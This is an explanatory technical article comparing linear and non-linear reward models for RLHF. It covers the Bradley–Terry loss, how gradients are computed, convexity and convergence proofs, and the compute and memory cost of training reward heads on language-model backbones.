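# Linear and non-linear reward models: accuracy on human preferences, gradients and training cost

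## What linear and non-linear reward models are

A reward model gives a numerical score to an output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Its developers train it on people's choices between two outputs, so that the preferred output gets the higher score. The simplest kind is linear. It describes each output by a list of numbers, called features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. A non-linear reward model puts at least one layer of further computation between the features and the score, so the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another.

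For language models, calling a reward model "linear" means little without saying what it is linear in. The usual reward model for text ends in a weighted sum, so its output is linear in the numbers being summed. But a large neural network computes those numbers from the text, so the output is highly non-linear in the words.

### From human choices to a policy

Developers use reward models to train another model, called the policy, which produces the outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked several outputs for others. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, with about 13,000 training prompts,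 and trained a reward model on the rankings, with 33,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy towards answers with high scores. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

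A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each made of a chosen and a rejected output. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons instead of more demonstrations because people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write down. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label records which answer the person chose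 but not why, so training on thousands of such pairs determines which of these properties earns the higher score.

In the reinforcement-learning step, developers rarely maximise the score alone, because a policy that drifts far from its starting point can find outputs that score well and are bad. They subtract a penalty for the distance from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this step:

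average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) and β the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response scores a point above another and β is 0.5, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. Another way to use a reward model, best-of-N, saves the compute of training the policy by leaving its weights unchanged. The policy draws N outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

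### The Bradley–Terry model

The step from choices to scores rests on a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that also serves to rank sports teams. Each competitor i has a hidden strength p_i above zero, and i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the version that reward models use. Write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can take any value, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i):

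P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training then looks for the parameters under which the recorded human choices are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over all preference pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When the two outputs have equal scores, the probability is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the chosen output leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it leads by 3, they are 0.95 and 0.05. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. The probability, the loss and the derivatives used in training depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. A score of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

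The logistic form assumes that every response has one true score, that each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). Assuming a Gaussian distribution instead would give a slightly different rule, the Thurstone model.

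They also distinguish ranking competitors from scoring text. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, 130 models met in 1.7 million comparisons. Each model had more than 26,000 matches on average, enough to estimate one number per model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. Estimating a separate number for each response therefore won't work. The score has to be a function of features, so that what the model learns from one pair applies to others. Linear and non-linear reward models differ in the function they use.

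The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen output gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 5. The loss is very different in these two cases, and so is the effect on a policy trained on the scores.

### The two formulas

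Write φ(x, y) for the list of features of a prompt and a response. The linear reward is

r = w · φ(x, y)

with one weight in w for each feature. For a preference pair the difference in scores is w · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected), so fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, a method that statisticians understand thoroughly. Springall proposed this form for paired comparisons in 1973, as Sun and colleagues note. It comes with guarantees. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that if the true reward is linear in d known features, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n, where n is the number of comparisons and the error counts most in those directions that the comparisons cover well.

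The condition is the hard part. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a linear reward requires somebody to know good features in advance, and that most recent work uses non-linear models because this is often too much to assume. The smallest non-linear model has one hidden layer:

r = v · g(Wφ + c)

The matrix W forms several weighted sums of the features, and c adds a constant to each. The activation function g then acts on each result separately, and v combines the outputs in a weighted sum. Common choices for g are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, Tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, and SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

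The model is non-linear only because of g. Without g, the formula becomes v · (Wφ + c), which multiplies out to (Wᵀv) · φ plus a constant. This is a single weighted sum again, and stacking more layers without g doesn't change that. For example, *OR Else* (2026) scores text with a hidden layer of 512 units on top of a vector of 2,048 numbers, a small network with about a million trainable parameters. Without its ReLU, 2,048 weights and one constant could produce the same scores as any setting of those million parameters.

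### A preference that no weighted sum can fit

Suppose people like long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones. Let a = 1 if the question is hard and 0 if it is easy, and let b = 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short. With the features written as (a, b), people prefer (1,1) to (1,0) and (0,0) to (0,1).

A linear reward is r = w_a·a + w_b·b. Preferring the long answer to the hard question requires w_a + w_b > w_a, so w_b must be positive, but preferring the short answer to the easy question requires 0 > w_b, so no value of w_b gets both right. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at w_b = 0, where every pair is a tie and the loss is 0.693, the same as with no training. If 70% of the pairs concern hard questions, the best w_b is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Pairwise accuracy is then 70%, which may look acceptable, but the reward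 model is wrong about every easy question. More data with the same mix would not fix this, and a policy trained on the reward model would learn to give long answers to easy questions too.

A network with two hidden units gets both pairs right:

r = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(b)

| Question and answer | a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(b) | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, short answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
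| Easy question, long answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hard question, short answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard question, long answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first hidden unit is above zero only when the question is hard and the answer is long. The second subtracts one point for any long answer, but on hard questions the first unit, with its weight of 2, adds two points. The chosen answer therefore scores exactly 1 higher in both pairs. Without the two ReLUs, the formula reduces to 2a + b − 2, a linear reward with a positive weight on length, which again ranks the easy pair incorrectly.

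### Why the prompt drops out

The weight w_a does not affect these comparisons, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question and the term w_a·a cancels. The same is true of every feature that describes only the prompt. Training cannot determine a weight for such a feature, because the loss is the same at any value of the weight.

Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences under the Bradley–Terry model and lead to the same best policy under the penalised objective. The missing weight is therefore harmless in itself. But a linear reward whose features describe either the prompt or the response, never the two together, ranks responses by the response features alone, so the ranking is the same for every prompt. For example, if it scores a long answer above a short one for one prompt,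 it does so for all of them.

Sun and colleagues argue that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would give w_a a value, but they would not solve the problem, because w_b would still be a single number with one sign.

Making the reward model non-linear doesn't fix this by itself either. If the reward is a non-linear function of the prompt plus a non-linear function of the response, the prompt term still cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt, so the ranking of responses is the same for every prompt. The model needs an interaction, meaning a quantity that depends on the prompt and response jointly, and it is useful to ask where a given design computes it.

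### Where the non-linearity can sit

The non-linearity can be in hand-made features. If a designer adds the product ab to the list, the linear reward 2ab − b gives exactly the scores in the table. The weights are as easy to fit and interpret as before, but the designer has to know that difficulty and length interact. Adding every pairwise product as a precaution quickly becomes impractical, since 4,096 features have more than eight million of them.

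The non-linearity can be in the reward head, the last part of a reward model, which maps a vector of features to the score. A linear head computes one weighted sum of the features. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) head has one or more hidden layers with an activation function between them, like the two-unit network above or the 512-unit one in *OR Else*. With an MLP head, the designer supplies the features a and b, and training finds the interaction between them.

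The non-linearity can also be in the backbone, the pretrained network that turns the prompt and response into a vector. For text, this is a language model without its final output layer. The developer feeds in the prompt and response as one sequence, and the network computes a vector, called the hidden state, at every token. In the usual models, each hidden state depends on its own token and all earlier ones, so the last hidden state depends on the whole prompt and response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which applies the loss to the output at the last token and discards the outputs at all others. According to Liu and colleagues, the vector has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. These numbers come from many non-linear layers that mix prompt and response, though nobody chose them as features of answer quality. If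 some direction in that vector space tracks "long answer to a hard question", the head can capture this interaction with a single weighted sum and doesn't need a hidden layer for it.

That is the best argument for the linear head, which is also the usual choice in practice. Lambert calls a small linear head on a language model the most common implementation, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the head as typically a single linear layer. *CRISP* (2026), a September paper on cultural norms, adds a new linear head to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and fine-tunes the backbone and head together. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), from July, uses the same kind of head but trains with LoRA, which takes fewer resources because it keeps the backbone's original weights fixed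 and trains small added matrices. The two general descriptions are better evidence of how common the design is than these two projects, which are only a small sample and both use small models.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning* warns that the backbone's vector also carries signals unrelated to human preference, which the reward model may inherit and amplify.

Whether a linear head is enough depends largely on whether the backbone is trained too. Zhu and colleagues treat φ as fixed in their theory, and they note in a footnote that this is a simplification because InstructGPT's reward training can also adjust φ. With a frozen backbone and a linear head, the reward model is linear in its trained parameters, and the head can use only what pretraining left in the hidden state. If the hidden state encodes an interaction only nonlinearly, a linear head cannot recover it, but a head with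 a hidden layer may. *OR Else* uses its MLP head on a frozen Llama model with a billion parameters. Fine-tuning the backbone can reshape the hidden state until the missing feature lies along a single direction, so an MLP head would probably add less accuracy there than on a frozen backbone.

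## How the gradient is computed

Gradient descent trains a reward model by changing its weights in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each step computes the gradient at the current weights, multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights. The gradient depends on how the loss changes with the scores and how the scores change with the weights. The first part is calculated the same way for every reward model trained on preference pairs, while the second differs between linear and non-linear models.

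### From the loss to the two scores

Let Δ = r_chosen − r_rejected be the score difference of a pair, so that the loss is −log σ(Δ). The logistic function has the derivative σ(Δ)·(1 − σ(Δ)). The derivative of log σ(Δ) is therefore 1 − σ(Δ), which equals σ(−Δ), and the chain rule gives

∇loss = −σ(−Δ) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected)

where ∇r is the gradient of a score with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent adds η · σ(−Δ) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected) to the weights, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−Δ) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, namely that people prefer the rejected output.

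| Score difference Δ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor σ(−Δ) | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.047 |

The factor is largest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the rejected output's score moves further above the preferred output's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) gives the same factor but wrongly claims that gradients are largest when the two scores are similar. The factor's rate of change, σ(Δ)·σ(−Δ), does peak when the scores are equal, at 0.25.

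The guide describes the weighting as a kind of automatic search for hard examples, which is fair if "hard" means "ranked wrongly". But those pairs include mislabelled ones. If an annotator clicked the wrong answer by accident, a good reward model will score the other answer higher, and the pair will have a factor close to 1.

Easy pairs soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, since the factor is only 0.007 at Δ = 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn format or when to refuse but not subtle truthfulness. The factor is probably part of the reason, because once the model has learned the obvious difference, the gradient is nearly zero on every pair.

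### The linear case

For r = w · φ, the gradient of the score with respect to w is φ itself, so

∇loss = −σ(−Δ) · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected)

The weight of a feature that describes only the prompt therefore has a gradient of zero and stays where it started.

In the example of hard and easy questions, with a for difficulty and b for length, the feature difference is (0, 1) for the hard question and (0, −1) for the easy one. If both weights start at zero, both pairs are ties with a factor of 0.5. The gradients are (0, −0.5) and (0, +0.5), which sum to zero, so the weights stay at zero. With 70% hard questions, the length weight rises to its best value of 0.85, where the hard pairs have a factor of 0.3 and the easy pairs a factor of 0.7. Training stops there because the two groups balance: 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. The easy pairs still have a large error and a large gradient, but that gradient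 can only change the length weight, which the hard pairs also need.

### One hidden layer

Now put the non-linearity between the features and the score. Write z = Wφ + c for the weighted sums that enter the hidden layer, so that r = v · g(z), and let W_k be the weights of hidden unit k. The chain rule gives

∂r/∂v_k = g(z_k)

∂r/∂W_k = v_k · g′(z_k) · φ

The derivative with respect to the constant c_k is the second line without φ. The gradient for the output weights v is the same as in a linear model, with g(z) in place of φ. If a developer fixed the hidden layer at random values and trained only v, the model would again be a logistic regression.

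In the second line, the activation's derivative g′ scales the gradient for each unit's weights. For ReLU, g′ is 1 when z_k is above zero and 0 when it is below, so a response that leaves a unit off adds nothing to that unit's gradient. For tanh, g′ is 1 at z = 0 and shrinks gradually in both directions, to about 0.01 at z = 3. For SiLU, g′ is never zero over a whole range as it is for ReLU. It is 0.5 at zero, 0.07 at −1 and slightly negative at −2.

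For a whole pair, the gradient for unit k is

−σ(−Δ) · v_k · (g′(z_k,chosen) · φ_chosen − g′(z_k,rejected) · φ_rejected)

If both gates are fully open, the gradient is the linear gradient multiplied by v_k, and the prompt features cancel as before. If only one is open, they don't cancel, so training can change a hidden unit's weight on question difficulty, which it can't do in the linear model.

### A language model with a head on top

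In a text reward model, the vector entering the head is itself the output of a deep network. Take a linear head, r = u · h, where h is the hidden state at the last token. The gradient of the score with respect to h is simply u. The head therefore passes the vector −σ(−Δ)·u back to the chosen response's hidden state and +σ(−Δ)·u back to the rejected one's. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule applied one layer at a time from the output towards the input, carries these vectors through the backbone. If J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the backbone's weights, those weights have the gradient

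−σ(−Δ) · (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀ u

Although the loss applies only at the last token, the gradient also reaches the computations made at the earlier ones.

With an MLP head, the vector u becomes Wᵀ(v ∘ g′(z)), where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A linear head passes back the same gradient direction for every response, with only the sign and size changing, while the direction from an MLP head depends on which hidden units are active and so can differ between hard and easy questions. If the backbone is frozen, this difference has no effect on training, because only the head's weights are updated.

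The example code in Lambert's book calls the same model twice, once on the chosen response and once on the rejected one. It subtracts the rejected score from the chosen score, computes the loss from the difference and averages the loss over the batch. Sun and colleagues call this use of one set of weights for both responses Siamese. Every weight contributes to both scores, so its gradient for each pair is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the two scores. When the two responses are very similar, these gradients nearly cancel.

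*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cancellation harms training. For a linear head, the length of the gradient is σ(−Δ) times the distance between the two hidden states. Suppose the model ranks two pairs wrongly by 1 point each, with hidden states 0.5 apart in one pair and 5 apart in the other. The head's gradient has length 0.37 for the close pair and 3.66 for the distant one. A step on the head changes Δ by η · σ(−Δ) times the squared distance, so the distant pair's score difference moves 100 times as far as the close pair's.

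For the backbone, there is only an upper bound on the gradient, and it assumes that responses with similar hidden states also have similar derivatives J. This is a strong assumption, because two texts can have nearly the same hidden states even if those states change differently when the backbone's weights change. The measurements support the assumption, though, since the gradient grew steadily with the distance between hidden states among pairs with almost the same Δ. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs had both the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs set a correct solution against a copy with one error, which is a difference a reward model should learn.

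NormBT reduces the effect of the distance between a pair's hidden states on the gradient by dividing the pair's loss by that distance. It also multiplies the loss by a running average of the distance, so that the typical pair keeps its weight. For linear heads trained with Gemma and Llama backbones of 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs, the NormBT paper reports gains of more than 5% on the reasoning pairs. The gradient's dependence on distance also suggests one possible benefit of adding a hidden layer to a frozen backbone. The distances are fixed for a linear head, but the gradient of an MLP head's output weights depends on the distance between the hidden layer's outputs, which training can increase.

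### One step on the two-unit network

The network r = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(b) already ranks both pairs correctly, with Δ = 1 for each. The factor σ(−Δ) is σ(−1) = 0.269 for both pairs, so training continues even though pairwise accuracy is 100%.

To compute the gradient for the output weights, which are 2 and −1, we subtract the two hidden units' outputs for the rejected answer from their outputs for the chosen one, then multiply the difference by −0.269. On the hard question, the outputs are (1, 1) for the long, chosen answer and (0, 0) for the short one, so the difference is (1, 1) and the gradient is (−0.269, −0.269). On the easy question, the outputs are (0, 0) for the short, chosen answer and (0, 1) for the long one, so the difference is (0, −1) and the gradient is (0, +0.269).

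The two questions' gradients sum to (−0.269, 0). The second component is zero because the hard question would weaken the second output weight, the penalty for length, by the same amount as the easy question would strengthen it. The first hidden unit is inactive for both answers to the easy question, so only the hard question contributes to the gradient for the first output weight. A training step can therefore raise that weight, which is how this model avoids the linear model's deadlock.

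The gated formula gives the gradient with respect to the hidden units' weights. The first unit's weighted sum is exactly zero for the short answer to the hard question and the long answer to the easy one, and the second unit's is exactly zero for both short answers. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no derivative there, and the usual convention is to set the gate to 0.

| Weights | Hard question | Easy question | Sum |
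|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights | (−0.269, −0.269) | (0, 0.269) | (−0.269, 0) |
| First unit's weights on (a, b) | (−0.538, −0.538) | (0, 0) | (−0.538, −0.538) |
| First unit's constant | −0.538 | 0 | −0.538 |
| Second unit's weights on (a, b) | (0.269, 0.269) | (0, −0.269) | (0.269, 0) |
| Second unit's constant | 0.269 | −0.269 | 0 |

The second unit started with zero weight on a, the difficulty of the question. The gradient for that weight is now 0.269, so a step of gradient descent makes the weight negative and reduces the length penalty on hard questions. In the linear model, the gradient for the weight on a is always zero.

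With η = 0.1, the total loss on the two pairs falls from 0.627 to 0.619 if only the output weights change, but rises to 0.649 if all the weights change. It rises because the first unit starts exactly at its corner for the long answer to the easy question. The step lifts the unit's weighted sum from zero to 0.11, which switches the unit on and adds 0.22 to the score of a rejected answer. The gradient did not include this effect because the convention treats the slope at the corner as zero. A smaller learning rate would not help, because any small step from this exact point raises the loss. Real features almost never land exactly on a corner, and away from corners a small enough step does lower the loss. But an ordinary step can also flip gates, which cannot happen in a linear model because it has none.

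### Convexity and separable data

The linear reward model's loss is convex, meaning that the loss halfway between two settings of the weights is never above the average of the losses at those settings. This is because each pair's second derivative along any direction is σ(Δ)·σ(−Δ) times the squared rate of change of Δ in that direction, which is never negative. If gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is zero, no other weights give a lower loss on the training pairs.

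A hidden layer removes this property, as the two-unit network shows. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their output weights, leaves the function and its loss of 0.627 unchanged. Halfway between the original and swapped weights, both units are identical and the network computes r = ReLU(0.5a + b − 0.5). This ranks the easy question wrongly, with Δ = −0.5, and the total loss is 1.287, about double.

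A zero gradient no longer guarantees a good fit. If both constants are −5, every unit is off for every input, so all scores are zero and all pairs are ties. All gradients are also zero, so training cannot leave this point even though much better weights exist.

The loss is convex, but it may have no minimum at finite weights. Suppose the data contain only hard questions, so that long answers always win. The loss, log(1 + e^(−w_b)), then keeps falling as w_b grows but never reaches its limit of zero. With a learning rate of 1, w_b is about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. The same happens whenever the data are separable, meaning that some linear reward ranks every training pair correctly. This is easy to achieve with many features. A linear head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can perfectly rank any 4,096 pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent, even if the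 labels are random.

Once a linear reward model ranks every training pair correctly, its accuracy on those pairs stays at 100% as the weights grow, but its predicted probabilities approach certainty. The larger scores also affect the policy. The best policy depends on the score r divided by the penalty β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The weights of a non-linear model can grow in the same way, because once the network ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying its output weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. A hidden layer also makes a perfect ranking of the training pairs easier to reach.

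Regularisation limits how large the weights grow. In the example, adding 0.005·w_b² to the loss stops the weight at 3.36. Training for a single pass over the data also limits the growth, and Lambert describes this as the most common practice for avoiding overfitting. Label smoothing, one of the baselines that Xie and colleagues compare with NormBT, treats each label as slightly uncertain. If the assumed chance of a wrong label is ε, the factor in the gradient becomes σ(−Δ) − ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor reaches zero at Δ = 2.2, and beyond that the gradient moves the scores closer together.

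### What the convergence proofs assume

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent converges for linear rewards. Whenever a step takes the weight vector outside a ball of radius F, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point in the ball, so the weights can't grow without bound. With features of length at most 1 and a learning rate of e^(−2F), the squared error in the weights after t steps shrinks at least as fast as (1 − 1/n)^t, where n is the number of pairs. The error is the difference from the weights that fit the training data best, counted only in directions in which the data vary.

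The convergence is exponential but can be slow. With 33,000 pairs, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reward data, the bound halves about every 23,000 steps, and each step uses the whole dataset. The bound is an upper limit, so actual training may converge much faster.

The paper's bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one grows roughly as e^(2F). This is because a larger F allows larger weights and therefore larger score differences Δ. When Δ is large, σ(Δ)·σ(−Δ) is tiny and the data give little information about the exact weights.

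If the true reward is not linear in the features, the bound has an extra term of 2ε, where ε is the largest error of the best linear approximation. More data does not reduce this term. In the example with hard and easy questions, the best linear fit with a constant term misses each of the four scores by 0.5. The extra term is then 1, which is the whole difference between the scores of the better and worse answers, so the guarantee would hold even for a policy that always gives the worse answer.

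Proofs for neural rewards mostly assume very wide networks. If a hidden layer has very many units, each with a small influence on the score, training can fit the data by changing each unit's weights very slightly. Almost all the ReLU gates then stay as they were at random initialization. With fixed gates, the score is linear in W, and the features are copies of φ, one for each unit, multiplied by that unit's gate and output weight. The reward is still non-linear in φ, but training is close to the convex problem of the linear case. However, the hidden layer then learns hardly any new features, and learning them is one of the main reasons for having it.

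Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, use this approach for an agent that explores an environment while people compare its behaviour with that of a baseline policy. Their reward network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. They draw the output weights at random, leave them fixed and train only the layer below. They assume that

- an infinitely wide network of this kind can represent the true reward;
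- inputs rarely fall close to a ReLU corner, which the two-unit example violates, with three of its four inputs exactly on one;
- comparisons with the baseline policy cover the relevant directions in the feature space.

They also assume a limit on the error in estimating the policy's future rewards. The policy's shortfall then has an upper bound with several terms, one of which shrinks as m^(−1/16), where m is the number of hidden units. Halving that term takes 65,536 times as many units. Ignoring constants, a million units reduce it only to 0.42 of its value with one unit. But a wider network makes other parts of the bound worse. The error from having a limited number of human comparisons is multiplied by quantities that increase with m, one of them exponentially in √m. Their experiment tests the linear version in an environment with 22 states and 5 actions. There is one feature for each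 of the 110 state-action pairs, so a linear reward can represent any reward function there.

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) studies a learner that repeatedly picks two options and observes which one is preferred. Its proof requires the network's width to grow with the number of rounds T, and the strictest conditions contain T^14, which is 10^28 for 100 rounds, before any constants. Another condition divides by λ₀⁴, where λ₀ measures how distinct the network's representations of the inputs are at random initialization. *Scalable Exploration for Neural Online Learning to Rank with Perturbed Feedback* (2022), which concerns ranking documents rather than reward models, also requires λ₀ to be above zero and notes that this holds if no two feature vectors are parallel. Preference pairs that differ in one detail have nearly parallel features, so λ₀ would be close to zero and the required width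 would be very large. No practical reward model meets such conditions, so experiments are needed to judge how well small MLP heads work.

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, allow a general neural reward model and alternate between training it and training the policy. The number of samples needed to bring the squared gap to the optimum down to ε grows as ε^(−7/2), apart from errors that more samples cannot remove. One of these errors depends on the width of the network that estimates the policy's future rewards, which is separate from the reward model.

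The theorem assumes weak gradient domination, which means that the gradient is at least as large as a constant times the gap between the objective's current value and its best achievable value. Under this assumption, any point with zero gradient is optimal. Neural networks do not satisfy this in general. For example, a Tanh network with all its weights at zero has a zero gradient but scores every response the same. The theorem therefore gives a rate only for networks that satisfy the assumption, and it does not identify which networks do. Gaur and colleagues describe the work of Du and colleagues as limited to linear rewards, although half of the theory in that work concerns the neural reward described above.

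In January 2026, Li, Yi and colleagues assumed in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the true reward is linear in fixed, known features, an assumption they called standard. They take the true rewards as given instead of fitting a reward model. They prove that the shortfall on new prompts of a policy trained on n prompts shrinks as n^(−1/2), plus a term for incomplete training that shrinks as T^(−1/8) over T steps of stochastic gradient ascent. In a language model, fixed features correspond to a frozen backbone with a linear head, so the theorem does not cover the more common practice of fine-tuning both together.

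## What training costs

Fine-tuning the backbone together with the head also takes much more compute than training the head alone. The backbone does nearly all the computation, so the compute a run needs depends mainly on whether gradients have to pass through it. An MLP head, which adds a non-linear layer between the hidden state and the score, adds very little compute to each run. But it needs more tuning, because developers must choose a width, a depth and an activation function, and each choice they test takes another run.

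### Operations per parameter

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, and each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass, which turns the text into a hidden state and a score, therefore needs about 2 operations per parameter per token.

The backward pass needs about 4. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives this from a single layer that multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, XW. Backpropagation then computes two products:

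gradient for the weights = XᵀG

gradient for the input = GWᵀ

The optimizer uses the gradient for the weights to update W, and backpropagation uses the gradient for the input to compute the gradients in the layer below. Computing each gradient takes as many operations as computing XW, so training takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter per token. The research group EleutherAI uses the same total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, but describes the resulting formula as a heuristic that can be inaccurate for some architectures.

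The count leaves out the step in which attention compares tokens with one another. How To Scale Your Model estimates that this step increases the computation by a fraction of about T/(8D) for a text of T tokens and a hidden size of D. With 1,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, it adds 1.5%. At that hidden size, it would equal the rest of the computation only at about 65,000 tokens.

Training takes less compute when the original weights stay fixed. LoRA replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank 64 for it has about 1 million. Training needs no gradient for W itself, which saves 2 of the 6 operations. But the gradient must still pass through W to reach the adapters in the layers below, so about 4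 operations remain. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

| Backbone | Forward | Gradient for layer inputs | Gradient for weights | Total per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 in every epoch |
| LoRA | 2 | 2 | close to 0 | about 4 in every epoch |
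| Frozen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2, once |

With a frozen backbone, the hidden states are the same in every epoch, or pass over the training data, so a developer can compute them once, store them as embeddings and train any number of heads on them.

### A head on 70 billion parameters

On a backbone with 70 billion parameters and a hidden size of 8,192, a linear head has 8,192 weights and perhaps a constant. A two-layer head of full width maps the 8,192 numbers to 8,192 hidden units and then maps those to a score. The first step takes 67 million weights, about 0.1% of the total. INF (2024) published a reward model with such a head, with a ReLU between the layers, on Llama 3.1 70B. The reward head replaces this language model's output layer, which has about a billion weights, so the reward model is smaller than the original even with the hidden layer.

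Suppose each response in a preference pair, together with the prompt, is 1,000 tokens long. Training the whole backbone on one pair takes 6 × 70 billion × 2,000 = 840 trillion operations. The head adds the following:

| Head | Parameters | Operations per pair, last token only | Operations per pair, every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 8 thousand | 98 thousand | 98 million |
| Two layers, full width | about 67 million | 805 million | 805 billion |

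The loss uses only the score at each response's last token, so the head has to run only twice per pair. Run this way, the two-layer head adds one millionth to the compute needed to train the backbone. Running it at every token adds 0.1%, less than a tenth of what attention between tokens adds.

INF's published code runs the head on the hidden states of all tokens, then picks out the score at the last token that isn't padding, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to the same length. In training, the gradients at the other tokens are zero, but ordinary matrix multiplication would still process them. Selecting the last non-padding token's hidden state first and applying the head only to it takes less computation and gives the same score, because the head treats each token separately. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with an MLP head. The difference hardly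 matters with a 70-billion-parameter backbone, but it grows as the head gets larger relative to the backbone.

If the embeddings are already on disk, only the head has to be computed. A full-width MLP head takes about 8,000 times as many operations as a linear one, but one epoch over 10,000 stored pairs with the MLP head still takes only about 8 trillion operations, which is 1% of what full fine-tuning needs for a single pair.

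### Memory

EleutherAI considers memory the dominant constraint on training costs. In full fine-tuning, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. Training also needs a gradient for each weight, and Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight. Developers often store these three values at 32 bits each, which adds 840 GB. The total of 980 GB requires at least 13 H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, before the model processes any tokens. The two-layer head accounts for about 1 GB of the total.

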